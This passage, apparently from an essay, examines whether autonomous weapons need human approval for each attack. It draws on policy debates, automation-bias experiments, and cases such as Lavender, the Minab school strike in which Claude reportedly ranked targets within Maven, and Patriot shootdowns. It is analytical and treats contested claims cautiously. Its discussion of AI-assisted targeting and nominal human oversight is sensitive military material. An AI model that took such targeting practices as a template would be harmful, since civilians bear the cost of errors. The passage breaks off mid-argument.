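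Ekelhof's example shows that the person who authorises an attack need not be the one who releases the weapon. The staff who approved the compound knew what it was, had time to study it and could have left it off the target list. They can be held accountable for choosing it, and the pilot for following the file. Premise 5 still holds if the relevant human is whoever approved the target with enough knowledge.

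Distributing control does not help the commander who sent the drone to the desert road, because nobody considered the truck, although people at several stages had considered the compound. Even when control is distributed, each person has to contribute something to the decision about this target, and in a long chain of people relying on each other, it might be that no one does. Distribution also makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because the analyst who knew the evidence was weak may be far from the officer who approved the strike.

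### The proposal to speak of command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the word "control" should be replaced with "command", because "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who manage every detail. Their model is Australian military doctrine, which distinguishes the two. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders.

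Hepworth and colleagues base their proposal on *mission command*, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and how much risk to accept, and the subordinates decide how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend it to robots as they become more capable, though they judge that machines can satisfy several principles of mission command only in some circumstances.

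The proposal clearly makes the commander responsible for the mission. But mission command works among humans partly because subordinates can answer for the decisions left to them. A lieutenant ordered to destroy launchers who fired on the truck would have to explain why. The drone can't, so only the commander can answer for the attack, and the commander never considered the truck. "Command" may describe how armies will use autonomous weapons better than "control" does, but it gives up the approval of each attack that the argument from accountability demands.

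### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is closer to Roff's later view than to a rule that a human must approve each attack. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, and the weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The official who presented the 2023 version told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

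Realistic testing helps people understand how a weapon fails. But "appropriate" doesn't specify when people must exercise judgement. If the drone had passed its tests and the commander had checked the road that morning, the attack on the truck might have complied with the directive even though nobody approved it. Roff regards the American phrase and meaningful human control as essentially the same standard. Australia's coalition partners use three different formulas, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, so in a joint operation the people who find a target might work under a different standard from those who strike it.

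In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that foresees a move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would put the human on the loop. The doctrine gives the speed of future warfare as a reason why fully autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both could be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about the future.

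CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

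The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a defence bill that would write the existing phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the bill would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A statute would prevent the Pentagon from dropping the requirement on its own, but it would not settle how much judgement is appropriate.

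### The talks in Geneva

In 2019 the United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons adopted a guiding principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle agrees with premise 3. It applies to a weapon's whole life cycle, from design to use, but it does not specify which human is accountable or require anyone to approve a particular attack.

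The group has since tried to be more specific. Its draft, as Davidovic quoted it in April 2026, called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. This wording implies that some of these weapons can be lawful. Davidovic observes that negotiators increasingly accept that humans may exercise the required judgement before deployment. In the desert road example, the commander's decision in the morning could count as that judgement.

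The ICRC wants firmer rules. A News reports that it asks states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. Since 2021 it has held that the restrictions should include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of use. For example, armies could use the remaining weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and a human would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. These rules would not ban a drone that hunts rocket launchers without approval, but they would keep it away from a road that drilling crews use, which would have saved the three people in the truck. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on the ICRC's blog, again calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

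At the review conference in November 2026, about 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of the year. Supporters fear that weapons without adequate human judgement will endanger civilians and leave nobody accountable. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy.

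The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. In earlier rounds, Russia had argued that the existing law of war was sufficient, and the United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct. The convention has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a new measure. These weapons also have no internationally agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which makes it harder to agree on what to prohibit.

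The compromise of 21 November gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not started negotiations at once, and pointed out that 163 states had called for them in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Stop Killer Robots thought the result was weak.

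Any resulting instrument may still not settle who is responsible when human control is missing. On the day the conference opened, the Asser Institute (2026) summarised Castellanos-Jankiewicz's criticism that the proposals do not deal with weapons that operate without human control where nobody can observe them. He wants enforceable duties for the states that deploy such weapons and liability for the companies that develop them. His proposal assumes that some attacks will happen without human authorisation, whereas the argument from accountability would forbid those attacks.

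### A condition set by contract

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sought assurances from the Pentagon that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Davidovic dates the dispute to March 2026 and notes that it helped reveal how widely the American military used language models.

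The courts have so far reached different results on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

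Anthropic's condition was narrower than premise 5 requires. If the army promised not to use Claude for autonomous weapons, it could still use the model to propose targets to an operator who has four seconds and no picture. A contract also gives rights to the supplier, not to the families of the dead, and the army can avoid its terms by buying from someone else. The government can fairly say that public authorities, not a company, should set the rules on the use of force, but the public rules do not yet guarantee the operator in the truck case a clear picture, proper training, enough time or the freedom to refuse.

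## The objection that human approval is nominal

An army can require a human to approve every attack and still leave the decisions to its software. Suppose an operator spends a few seconds on each proposed target and approves nearly all of them. This meets the requirement, but almost the same attacks would have happened if the software had fired by itself, so the operator hardly made the decisions. If a strike mistakenly hits a truck full of drilling pipes, investigators will find the operator's name on the approval, and the operator will take the blame.

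In *nominal oversight*, a human formally approves the machine's proposals but almost never changes them. If most oversight is like this, the rule does little for the people under attack, and premise 5 is false, because it is unfair to hold operators accountable for decisions they did not really make.

The test of human oversight is whether the operator rejects the software's wrong proposals. A high approval rate does not prove that oversight is nominal, because if the software is right 99 times in 100, a careful operator who checks everything will also approve about 99 proposals in 100.

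### Harm to victims and harm to operators

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An operator may see pipes sticking out past a truck's tailgate and still trust the machine's label, "rocket launcher". When the machine gives no warning, an operator may also miss a danger to the people the weapon would hit.

People have a reason beyond laziness for this bias, since checking takes effort that is usually wasted if the software is usually right. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of earlier experiments found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Better software may therefore make fewer mistakes while its users catch a smaller share of them.

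A *moral crumple zone* is a human who takes the blame for a failure that the wider system produced. Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, took the term from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, but harms the operator.

Either harm can occur without the other. If an operator carelessly accepts a wrong label and the army hides the result, three people die because of automation bias but nobody is blamed. There is a moral crumple zone without automation bias if the army punishes an operator for a mistake in a distant database even though the operator checked everything on the screen. A remedy for one may do nothing about the other. For example, immunity for operators would prevent unfair blame but not the deaths in the truck.

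### Experiments on people who receive machine advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people change a decision to kill when a machine disagrees. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. Participants then sent a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial pictures for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

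The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
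| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's final answers were worse than chance. This can happen because people who defer to a robot when it disagrees with their correct answers replace those answers with wrong ones.

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, so giving someone the final say is not enough to stop them from deferring. But participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Someone unsure what the picture had shown might reasonably assume that a partner supplied for the task would do better than chance. Participants who changed their answers had been less sure of them. Among the students, their average confidence was about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers.

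Participants in both experiments were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more resistant to bad advice to attack than to bad advice to hold fire.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a different task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

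Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. The estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while people who know a lot understand its limits. These figures measure reliance, not error, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

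Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Across all the trials in these rounds that included AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

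The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still undergoing testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Officers should respond to evidence about testing as the cadets did, because it indicates how far to trust a system.

But cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Both groups failed to follow it in about 45 per cent of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answers. Teaching operators to distrust machines is not a solution, because rejecting correct advice can kill people too. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner before the crew shot it down.

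People may also treat moral advice differently from factual advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. These are written self-reports, and people may not notice when they defer. Besides, the error in the truck case is factual. An operator might never let software decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable, yet still believe it when it labels a truck a rocket launcher.

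### What these results show about trained officers

None of these experiments can establish how often officers approve wrong targets in war. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The West Point task is closer, but it took about 12 minutes and nobody's life depended on it. The participants were cadets, not serving officers, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Real reviewers work in teams with lawyers and files of evidence, which may help them, but they may also be exhausted and under orders to find more targets.

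The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. They had military training and lessons on AI, but they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training was responsible. They also did not test whether cadets would miss a danger when the machine gave no warning.

In the experiments, people who were free to reject a machine's advice often followed it when it was wrong, so an army cannot assume that a human in the loop will catch the software's mistakes. How often they did so varied widely, however. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in fewer than one in ten of the cases where the AI was wrong, which counts against the idea that people inevitably defer to machines.

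### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza to assassinate. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands of civilian deaths* (Meyer, 2024) summarises their claim that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely their data, such as phone records and social media connections, matched those of known militants. People with high scores reportedly became possible targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

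Sources whom the publications described as Israeli intelligence officers said the army knew that the system was only 90 per cent accurate. One source quoted in an extract in Longreads (2024) said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, using this time to make sure that the target was male.

If these claims are true, the check was almost useless. If "90 per cent accurate" means that one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking the target's sex would remove the women among them, but every wrongly listed man would pass. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

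The Israeli army denies this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that it attacks only military targets, follows the rule of proportionality and investigates exceptional incidents. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army rejected "outright" the claim that its AI tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

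The evidence is too weak to settle the dispute. The sources are anonymous, and Meyer says Fortune could not verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) argues that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems, though it judges that the army has used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claims that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They argue that Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required.

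The army's reply does not settle the question of oversight either, because officers can approve names from a database as quickly as names from any other source. Records of how long they spent reviewing names and how many they rejected would be better evidence of oversight than what Lavender is called.

The dispute also affects who deserves the blame. If officers skipped checks that the army required, automation bias is a plausible explanation. But +972's sources said that the army did not require officers to examine the evidence behind Lavender's choices. If the sources are right, the officers were following a policy, and the people who set it are mainly responsible for accepting the errors. Attributing the errors to automation bias would then misrepresent a decision by senior commanders as a mental lapse by their subordinates.

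### The campaign against Iran and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Later reports put the number of children killed at 123.

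The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a tool with no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database still listed the site as a military installation when the war began.

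The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. The collapse of negotiations with Iran had left them only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. The US Central Command team responsible for reducing harm to civilians had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school.

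The military planned the campaign using the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets and weapons. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

AI's contribution to the attack on the school is much less clear. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. If so, those staff showed a form of automation bias, treating the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. But the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late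 October, so these claims rest on officials' accounts. None of the reports establishes that AI alone decided to attack the school, or that Claude in particular made an error about it.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with outdated information.

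A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. The United States has denied the mission's claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

Several groups of specialists looked at the Minab strike and all relied on the same false record, so it is not a simple case of an operator approving a strike without looking. Li and colleagues' result on monitors implies that adding reviewers does not help if they all have the same misleading information. There was also a gap in active responsibility, since some staff apparently expected the software to detect outdated intelligence, while its maker says that this was not its function.

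The case also shows how a moral crumple zone could form. If the military punished only the last officer to approve the target, that officer would take the blame for missing a warning that had been in an unconnected system since 2019. "Humans were to blame" may be true, but it does not identify which humans. Those who left the databases unconnected or cut the civilian-harm team may deserve more of the blame than anyone who approved the strike.

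### How much time there is for each target

A rate of 1,000 strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds. Staff can spend longer than that reviewing each target, because several people can work at once and some targets can be reviewed before the day of the attack.

Suppose an army has to review 1,000 targets in one day, with ten reviewers on duty around the clock. If one person reviews each target, that person has a little over 14 minutes to do it. If each target must instead pass five kinds of specialist, with two of each on duty, each specialist has less than three minutes per target.

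The cut to the civilian-harm team makes a bigger difference. One person working an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, while ten people would have nearly five minutes. Even if the work were spread over several days, ten people would still have ten times as long for each target.

More time would help only if reviewers used it to look at new information. A reviewer who spent fourteen minutes on a record that listed the Minab site as a naval facility would not have found out about the school. But the school had its own website and was active on social media, so a few minutes of searching elsewhere might have revealed it.

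### How many errors a reviewer catches

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors and a hurried one catches 10 per cent. For simplicity, assume that neither rejects a correct proposal.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong targets attacked | 20 | 45 |
| Proposals approved | 97.0% | 99.5% |
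| Share of attacks that hit a wrong target | 2.1% | 4.5% |

Both reviewers satisfy a rule that a human must approve each attack, and both approve nearly everything, but the hurried one allows more than twice as many wrongful attacks. If an army reported only approval rates, the two reviewers would look almost the same.

A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two make their mistakes independently. If each careful reviewer misses 40 per cent of the errors, two would together miss 16 per cent, which leaves eight wrong attacks out of 50. Five would miss about 1 per cent, or fewer than one error on average. But if all five trust the same false record, the last four may catch nothing that the first one missed. The five kinds of specialist who reviewed the school in Minab could each have been competent and still have added almost no protection.

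### Remedies

An army can limit the number of proposals each reviewer handles. To give each of 1,000 targets an hour of one person's time in a single day, it would need 125 people working eight hours each. With only 20, it could review 160 targets. This limit means fewer strikes, and some targets will move before anyone has reviewed them. But buildings don't move, and an army can check their status long before a war begins, so this is a weak excuse for rushing their review.

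It can also make reviewers record their reasons. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people should think about a case before they see the AI's recommendation, or see the recommendation only if they ask for it. Similar measures reduced excessive trust in AI in an earlier experiment, although the task was planning healthy meals. Written reasons would also help investigators and could protect a careful operator from unfair blame, but they lose most of their value if software writes them. A reviewer who signs a legal justification drafted by Claude may only be giving a second nominal approval.

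Independent evidence would have been the most useful remedy for Minab. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts propose having software compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a human. American doctrine already includes an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it before the strike. Making it compulsory would be a simple reform. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly built tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, but these will add little protection if they consult only the same database.

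Independent evidence is harder to find for other targets. A public map can show that a building is a school, but not whether a man on a list of suspected militants is a militant.

Audits of refusal rates can reveal some nominal oversight. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a reviewer has refused none of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer is not doing the job. But a normal refusal rate is weak evidence of careful review. In the example above, the careful reviewer refuses 30 proposals, all of them errors. Someone who refused 30 at random would have the same refusal rate but stop only one or two errors on average.

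A better audit would plant proposals that the auditors know to be wrong among the real ones, then count how many each reviewer catches. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The army would have to make sure that none of the planted targets could be sent to a weapon. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people seem to check less when the software is almost always right.

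Training is the remedy governments favour most. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls on states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. The results from West Point give some reason to hope that training works. But in the survey of nine countries, people with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice more than people with almost none. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust the system more, so training should include practice with the system's actual mistakes.

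### Whether nominal oversight refutes the requirement

Nominal oversight refutes premise 5 if "authorised" means only that a human pressed a button. A defender can reply that the premise covers only approvals that meet the conditions of knowledge, time and freedom to refuse. On this reading, an army that relies on hurried approval violates the requirement but does not show that it is mistaken.

This reply works only if armies can meet the stricter requirement. The experiments give no reason to think they can't, since reviewers' performance varies with their background and the remedies are mostly ordinary management. But armies adopt this software largely to strike more targets with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used Maven and about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Thorough review would give up part of that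 gain, so an army at war will be under pressure to review less thoroughly. A rule that requires human approval but doesn't limit volume or test the reviewers will therefore tend to produce nominal oversight.

Nominal approval is still better than none, because even the hurried reviewer stops five wrong attacks in every 1,000 proposals. Critics might argue that it is worse, because it makes the operator look responsible and lets everyone else escape blame. But removing this check to spare the reviewer from blame would be perverse. A better response is to keep the reviewer and blame the commanders who set the pace.

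That response is fair, but it is another case against premise 4, because a commander who only sets the pace has not authorised any particular attack. A defender could say that the commander answers only for the pace, and that somebody must still answer for the choice of target. In the Minab case, many people could be asked about that choice, but they would probably say that the database listed the school as a military site.

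## The objection that human approval is too slow

Critics of requiring human approval often say that it takes too long. They may mean that a missile will hit before anyone can react, that jamming has cut the link between a drone and its operator, or that an army that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. These problems need different answers. A faster operator would not restore a jammed link, and a crew seconds from being hit faces a more immediate danger than an army that might lose to a faster one.

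### Weapons that fire in automatic mode

In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, so this one would have hit the ship about five seconds later.

Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Once a sailor has switched on its automatic mode, the radar searches for objects approaching the ship, and the computer uses their speed and course to work out which ones are threats. The gun then aims and fires by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the United States and other countries have had such weapons for decades.

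A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. Five seconds is enough for that, but hardly enough to work out whether the radar has found a missile or a friendly aircraft. In the survey experiment in nine countries, participants had seven or ten seconds just to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one by its shape. The gun also needs part of the five seconds to hit the missile.

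Crews can sometimes approve an attack quickly if they have settled most of the questions beforehand. The commander of another destroyer, USS Carney, said that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. According to Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, the sailors still had to decide whether and how to respond, using responses they had planned in advance.

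Lack of time is a good reason to do without human approval only when waiting is itself likely to get people killed, as when a missile is approaching a ship and the crew may die if they hold fire. An operator who has too little time to examine the truck on the desert road can hold fire without that risk.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

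John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where software is more likely to mistake one object for another, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew too fast for a human to control each step of the response.

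During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first, on 22 March, was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

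The crew could check little else. The Tornado's equipment for answering the signal had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider airspace. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models used worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them.

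The inquiry listed all of these among the causes, along with training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system. It found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that nobody was charged or disciplined.

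According to the British account, people approved this attack. The crew had a minute, much longer than the five seconds on the Gravely, and lacked information more than time. The Cove notes that the officer with authority to fire relied solely on the system's recommendation, so the approval was close to nominal.

After this, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire until someone switched them to ready. On 2 April, Hawley writes, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

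According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command's official summary gave a different account, in which two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each was made more confident by the others' reports, and the command centre ordered the launch. If Central Command is right, the launch was authorised in error, but if Hawley is right, it was never authorised, because the officer did not realise that the order would fire a missile.

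An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and relied on hindsight. Central Command eventually announced that no one would be disciplined. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the crews responsible.

These deaths resulted from very few errors. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. The two shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 per cent of the eleven American Patriot engagements because there were so few enemy missiles to engage. The board called for more operator control. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found automation bias among the operators but traced it to earlier decisions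 by designers, trainers and commanders. Tests had shown for years that the software misclassified aircraft, but training had not covered the problem.

The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved the specific attack. There were no more launches in that campaign. But as Hawley points out, ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this kind of human approval, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. Even so, a working data link would probably have done more to protect the Tornado than extra time, and it would not have slowed the Patriot crew down.

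### When the radio link fails

Most small attack drones in Ukraine need a pilot, who steers by live video. A jammer drowns out the radio signal, and a drone that loses its signal on the final approach will probably miss. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the signal is lost. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy is still rare, and that drones use autonomy mainly for terminal guidance, navigating through jamming and avoiding collisions.

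Suppose the operator watching the desert road sees a real rocket launcher and marks it, and the link to the drone drops ten seconds before impact. The operator has already approved an attack on this vehicle, in this place, on the basis of a picture. An artillery crew can't call back a shell either, and its approval still holds after the shell is fired. If the drone hits the launcher, the operator was the human in the loop and can answer for the attack.

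That approval doesn't cover everything that could happen in the ten seconds. If the pipe truck passes in front of the launcher and the software starts following the truck instead, the drone will attack something the operator never chose or authorised. The operator can still answer for taking the risk of such a switch, which testers should have measured. Even if the drone stays on the launcher, the crew might raise their hands, or a family might run up to the vehicle. With a working link, the operator could break off the attack. Such changes become more likely the longer the drone flies alone, so ten seconds without contact is much easier to defend than ten minutes.

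If the link drops before anyone has marked a target, nobody has approved an attack. A drone that then picks its own target, as those near Bakhmut reportedly did, is operating with the human out of the loop. The fact that jamming prevented approval is not a reason for the drone to attack without it. Engineers can program the drone to turn back or to crash on empty ground. The cheapest attack drones cost about $400, according to The Cipher Brief, so losing one matters less than letting the target escape, since it may go on to kill soldiers.

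Both armies also use drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which keeps the link to the operator when radio is jammed. Danger to the operators is perhaps a stronger reason for autonomy than jamming. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to get operators off the battlefield. But his more immediate goal is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them without giving up human approval, provided the links work.

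### The fear of losing to a faster enemy

Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, describes war as a race to make better and quicker decisions, and thinks the side that decides faster will probably gain momentum even if its decisions are imperfect. Keith Dear, an executive at the technology company Fujitsu, compares war with stock trading, which people have largely handed over to computers because computers are faster. He called keeping someone in the loop "a choice to lose", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that need no human decision to kill. He asks whether European countries can in good conscience send forces to face such weapons without having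 similar ones.

Their argument can be put in four steps.

1. The side that acts faster tends to win, even if it makes somewhat more mistakes.
2. Waiting for human approval slows an army down.
3. Some enemies will not wait.
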